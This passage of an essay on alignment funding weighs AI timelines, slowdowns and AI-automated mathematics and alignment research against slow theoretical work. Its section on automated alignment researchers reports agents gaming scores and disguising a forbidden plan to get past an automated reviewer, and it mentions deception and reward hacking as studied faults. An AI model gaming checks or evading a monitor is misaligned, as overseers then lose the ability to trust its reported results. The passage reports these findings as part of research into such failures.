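Long before the present forecasts, Ord argued in 2014 that early labour is mostly best spent on setting the field's course and helping it grow, leaving direct work on the problem for later. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) summarises his argument. For example, if a researcher spends a year recruiting two others who each work for ten years, that year produces twenty years of work. A researcher who finds in the first year that everyone is asking the wrong question improves all the work that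 follows.

Both kinds of benefit take time. If the deadline is three years away, the two recruits will do at most four years of work between them, some of it while they are still learning. Cotton-Barratt therefore argued that uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to do more direct work now. Only people already in the field can work on a risk that comes soon, while many others will have a chance to work on one that comes late.

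He estimated how much this matters with his rule for problems of unknown difficulty, which makes an extra year of work worth ten times as much in a scenario that will receive a tenth of the work. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within twenty years as in the fifty years after that, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. So extra work aimed at the early scenario was worth

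0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

times as much as extra work aimed at the late one.

In a second model, work done now attracts more work later. This assumption favours the late scenario, which came out ahead with a ratio of about 0.66. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded only weakly that the field should pay more attention to early AI. Estimates of the amount of work the late scenario would receive also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 times as much.

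The twenty years end in 2035, and few forecasters would now think AI as unlikely to arrive by then as his colleagues did. If AI were equally likely to arrive in either period and the other estimates stayed the same, the ratios would be 15 and 3, so both models would favour the early scenario.

Short timelines change which theory to fund, but they don't rule theory out. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for early AI might make assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive, so that they solve at least some cases. By that standard, singular learning theory and the Alignment Research Center's work on neural networks are better preparation for early AI than a search for definitions that fit any possible agent.

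### Why long timelines may deserve extra weight

A scenario's probability is only half of what a donor needs. The other half is leverage, or how much the donor's work can change the outcome if that scenario happens. Suppose a funder puts a 70 per cent chance on a short timeline and 30 per cent on a long one. A million dollars of quick experimental work reduces the risk by one unit in the short scenario and does nothing in the long one. A million dollars of theory is useless in the short scenario and reduces the risk by three units in the long one:

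quick work: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

theory: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

Theory is the better buy, although it will probably arrive too late.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

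Forethought thinks that researchers who can start immediately may well meet that standard, but that donors have more leverage in the 2035 scenario. A very large sum is hard to spend well in only a year or two, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Forethought also says that effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. After eight years at that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large.

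More resources later can also be a reason to postpone the work, because if the timeline is long, a better-funded field could develop the theory in the 2030s. This reason is weaker for work that has to happen in sequence. If a theory needs fifteen years of results that each build on the last, hiring three times as many people in year ten won't make up for a late start, so a funder who wants the theory by 2041 has to begin now.

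Ord makes a similar case in *Broad Timelines* for projects that take years to produce results, such as foundational research and training students. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of its value. It would keep far less if the November forecasters are right. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

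### Does too much safety work assume long timelines?

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, claims that the large majority of AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is at least two decades away, but he gives it a 25 to 75 per cent chance of arriving within five years. He wants less of the slow, academic-style research and more work that could produce results quickly, especially talking to policymakers and drafting laws.

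Ord has almost the opposite impression. He thinks the world prepares too little for early AI, but that the people already working on AI safety hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it.

Neither of them counted staff. Estimates for 2025 put only about 6 per cent of the field's staff in speculative programmes, which is hard to reconcile with Dickens's claim, at least for technical work. His complaint may apply better to policy research, which was closer to his subject. Even a small share can be too large if the work will almost certainly come too late to help, and Dickens's argument has become stronger since the November forecasts.

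### Could a slowdown move the deadline?

Most of these forecasts would change if developers slowed down, and far more people inside the industry now want them to. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It said the world lacks those tools today. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that on 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chairman of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

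Their actions since then have been less encouraging. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that by December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models improve, but disagreed about how to measure it and when to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also written that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Ord is more hopeful, and argued in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a treaty between the United States and China is possible.

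The value of a slowdown depends on its length. On Ord's figures, a programme that will have results in 2038 has a 50 per cent chance of being too late. If the probability rises evenly between 2031 and 2038, delaying AI by six months lowers that chance to about 48 per cent, and the programme still isn't worth starting. A three-year delay lowers it to about 37 per cent, which is just enough to make the programme worthwhile. A slowdown that can last only as long as the American lead would therefore do little for slow theoretical work unless that lead is several years long, though it could give a programme that is almost finished enough time to produce results.

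A long pause in AI development can matter to a funder who isn't confident it will happen. If research has a 50 per cent chance of arriving too late without a pause, a 25 per cent chance of a pause long enough for every late result to arrive in time lowers that risk to 37.5 per cent. If the risk is 80 per cent without a pause, lowering it to 37.5 per cent takes about a 53 per cent chance of one.

Work on making a pause possible also competes with theory for funding. A pause would give every slow programme more time, including those nobody has funded yet. But people would have to decide when to end it, so a theory they could use to tell whether a system was safe would be worth more than it is now.

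### Benefits that arrive early

So far, the example has assumed that a programme produces nothing until it succeeds completely. Suppose the early stage also produces benefits worth $1 million that arrive well before any likely deadline. The expected gain becomes 4 − 8L, and the early stage is worth funding if the chance of being late is below 50 per cent, up from 37.5 per cent. If the early benefits are worth $2 million, they cover the stage's whole cost, and the deadline no longer affects whether to start.

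Singular learning theory has the strongest case for benefits of this kind. Researchers have already used it to trace a reward model's faults to particular training data, and that technique could be useful even if nobody explains why neural networks generalise. Work on provable safety also produces verified software, which is useful even if nobody builds a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI system. The Alignment Research Center's methods for estimating rare events could become useful before it can explain a whole network, but only once they work on trained networks.

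Most agent foundations research can't make models much safer until more of the theory is in place. Its early benefits are mainly clearer questions and trained people. The questions are useful only if they change what other researchers do, and the training only if people can move to more urgent work. A mathematician who has spent two years on infra-Bayesianism may be able to help with interpretability within months, but a student who has just started a doctorate may not finish in time to help.

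A funder can ask applicants which results would still be useful if the work had to stop at the end of 2028, and who would use them. It can then value those results separately, without multiplying their value by the chance that the complete theory arrives in time.

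## Does AI that does research favour starting now or waiting?

A theorem that takes a mathematician a year to prove today might take an AI system a week next year, which is a reason for a funder to wait. But an AI system needs a clear question and someone who can judge its answer, and working out the question and training the person may take years.

### AI as a mathematician

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. According to *AI-assisted proof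 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search to an area of mathematics in which a pair of ideas could perhaps be combined, and he says that Claude made a key suggestion towards the end of the proof.

Less than two weeks later, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The counterexample shows that a bounded linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space need not map any smaller part of the space into itself, apart from trivial cases.

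Some of these results are cheap. In the summer OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at a stated cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If nine attempts failed for every one that worked, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, still much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

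AI agents can also work through very long arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how agents produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by about 100 mathematicians.

People may take much longer to understand such results. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". In October OpenAI released 372 papers of new results. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas would eventually find some.

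An alignment theorem may be useful even if nobody can read its proof. For example, a gatekeeper for an electricity grid only needs the proof to be valid. But an engineer who wants to extend a theorem from random networks to trained ones has to know why it is true.

### AI results in alignment theory

AI has already disproved one conjecture in alignment theory, the Alignment Research Center's stronger version of the matching sampling principle.

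Adding up random sampling's expected squared error, Var / N, for every number of samples from 1 to N gives

Var × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

This total is about 7.5 times the variance for a thousand samples and 14.4 times for a million, and it grows without limit. The centre conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps the total finite, which would require the method's error to fall slightly faster than sampling's. If that were true, researchers might have found mechanistic methods by searching for methods with a finite total. AI systems are much better at searching for a finite total than for a "mechanistic" method, because only the total has an exact definition.

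Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The counterexample disproves a conjecture closely related to the main one, which is now very likely false. By then the centre had worked on the topic for around six months and was about to publish. It checked the counterexample in Lean and stopped prioritising the topic.

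The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now call this a "strategic mistake", even given what they knew at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. The centre has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

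This is the best direct evidence for waiting, since it comes from theorists criticising their own decision. But the year's work produced methods that beat sampling on several problems, and a finite total is still sometimes a helpful target to give AI systems. People also had to formulate the conjecture before a model could refute it, and then study the counterexample to check that it revealed a fundamental obstacle rather than just a loophole in the wording.

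Singular learning theory has also benefited from AI that does research. Watanabe's results rely on resolution of singularities, a theorem that lets mathematicians change coordinates until a complicated loss looks, near each point, like a product of powers of separate parameters, and then calculate the learning coefficient from those powers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that AI agents at Resolution wrote a proof of this theorem in Lean in about a week, for an estimated $135,000. One researcher had first worked with agents on a 112-page plan.

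The agents formalised a theorem that was decades old, rather than discovering new mathematics. But Resolution has already used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes to automate more of the work on sampling, which its methods for choosing training data depend on. In 2023 few people would have paid for such a long formal proof. This one cost $135,000, less than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Timaeus in 2025.

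### AI as an alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tested whether AI agents could do experimental alignment research without help. It used ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and small open models that showed them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them out and shared their results.

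Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks, and on each one the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other would score 30 per cent instead of 50.

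The best methods scored from 26 per cent on giving in to users to 82 per cent on deception and 96 per cent on reward hacking. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods may have had side effects, though. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, and the check on general ability was too imprecise to rule out drops of that size.

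Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, excluding the chips that train the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour.

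The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents didn't need human guidance on this kind of task.

The agents sometimes tried to cheat, as agents had in an Anthropic study in April. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the count includes only what the monitor detected.

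The agents also tended to choose similar methods. In work on models giving in to users, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic approach, which was also the dominant one in published research. A funder that replaces a varied group of researchers with copies of one model may therefore get more work done but explore fewer ideas.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an alignment test to 65 per cent. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The test covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that an AI system can align its successor in general.

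### When people can't check the answer

Chen and colleagues chose faults that a benchmark can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated researchers can be dangerous when only human judgement can assess their work, because people may miss the errors.

Some invented numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose that agents write 100 alignment proposals, of which five are sound. Reviewers approve 70 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the rest:

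sound proposals approved: 0.7 × 5 = 3.5

unsound proposals approved: 0.2 × 95 = 19

Only about 16 per cent of the approved proposals are sound, and producing ten times as many proposals wouldn't change that share. If better reviewers approved only 5 per cent of unsound proposals, the share would rise to about 42 per cent.

Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. But *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, explains that a checker cannot guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore checked the statement as well as the proof, and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because counterexamples were already known for Banach spaces, a broader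 class.

That check was possible because mathematicians agree on what a Hilbert space is. Researchers have no agreed definition of agency, so they can't check a formal definition of it in the same way.

### Mathematics and definitions

Each speculative programme involves some well-posed mathematical problems that AI could take over and some choices about definitions that people still have to make or judge.

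| Programme | Well-posed problems | Choices of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Estimating the average output of a given type of network | What "mechanistic" means, and what form an explanation should take |
| Other agent foundations | Tighter regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners | What counts as an agent or a goal |
| Singular learning theory | How large the formulas' errors are with realistic amounts of data | What behaviour training should aim for |
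| Provable safety | Proving that a program meets its specification | What the specification and the world model should contain |

The boundary moves as researchers make their questions more precise. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in June that nobody there had known how to approach the use of real-world data, but that within a few months it had become a series of bounded technical questions. The centre can also give different types of network to different academics. But nobody has managed to turn one of its older hopes, detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, into a precise conjecture. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the programme is deciding what behaviour to reward. A usable answer would have to distinguish an AI system that improves the world from one that only persuades its user that it has done so.

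AI can help with definitions by showing that a proposed one fails. The OpenAI model did this when it ruled out the centre's most promising formal substitute for "mechanistic". Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, expects theory to be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. In his interview with Reed, he also argued that negative results are valuable because AI companies can learn from them which methods to abandon.

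Bad definitions could become harder to remove once AI agents start building on them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warns that a badly run effort to formalise all of mathematics would probably do lasting damage. Alignment theory may be more vulnerable than mathematics. Agents could prove thousands of theorems about a poor definition of agency, and a funder might mistake the number of theorems for progress.

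### The example with a cheap follow-up

Suppose that AI cuts the cost of the follow-up in the two-stage example from $30 million to $5 million. With the same 4.9 per cent chance of a success worth $200 million, a funder who skips the early stage and pays for the follow-up immediately gains, in millions,

0.049 × 200 − 5 = 4.8

An early test with a perfect signal costs 2 and lets the funder avoid the unpromising programmes. The follow-up is worth 75 for a promising programme, so the gain is

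0.1 × 75 − 2 = 5.5

The test is now only slightly better than no test, because following up on a poor programme loses 3 instead of 28. The most that any test can save, before subtracting its own cost, has therefore fallen from 25.2 to 2.7.

With a noisy signal, which catches 70 per cent of promising programmes and wrongly passes 20 per cent of the rest, the test is a waste of money. After a bad signal, a programme still has a 4 per cent chance of being promising, and the follow-up is worth

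0.04 × 75 − 0.96 × 3 = 0.12

The funder should therefore pay for the follow-up regardless of the signal, and the gain is 4.8 − 2 = 2.8. Although cheap AI labour makes the field more valuable, it reduces the value of early screening.

The conclusion changes if the follow-up cannot happen without the early work, for example because that work produces the questions that AI will answer. The funder then chooses between a gain of 2.8 and nothing, so the early stage is worth funding even if it gives no useful signal.

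All of these figures assume that people recognise every success. If they recognised only half, the expected benefit would fall from 9.8 to 4.9, and paying for the follow-up immediately would lose 0.1. Having people who can judge the final answer is therefore worth up to 4.9 per programme, far more than a perfect early test. A funder can't buy that ability at short notice, because specialists take years to train.

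### What a funder saves by waiting

The argument for waiting is strongest when AI will soon do the same work much faster. If a proof takes a person a year now and will take an AI system a week next year, a funder who waits gets the proof at almost the same time for far less money. ARIA relied on similar reasoning when it cancelled its competition.

Waiting is riskier when the work will still take a year whether people or AI do it. In the example with a cheap follow-up, a perfect signal and an early stage that has to come first, each extra 10 percentage points in the chance of being too late costs the funder 0.8. Waiting can save at most the early stage's cost of 2, so it isn't worthwhile if it adds more than 25 points to that chance.

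In Toby Ord's March forecast, the chance that transformative AI has arrived rises by about four percentage points a year between 2031 and 2038. The loss from a year's delay would then be about 0.3, and waiting would be worthwhile if it made the early stage about a sixth cheaper. Someone who expects such AI in 2027 or 2028 should be much less willing to delay work that AI can't speed up.

Resolution argues that work should start now because theory gives researchers better ways to decide which directions to pursue, which makes more automation possible. This is plausible, and Resolution's Lean library is an early example, but Resolution has an obvious reason to believe it, since it has $160 million to spend on theory and automation. A fairer test would give agents the same research question with and without the theory, and have outsiders compare the results.

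A funder could ask a theorist applying for a grant which parts of the proposal an AI system is likely to finish within a year. It could then postpone those parts and pay now for someone to state the remaining questions precisely, work through small examples and train people to judge the answers.
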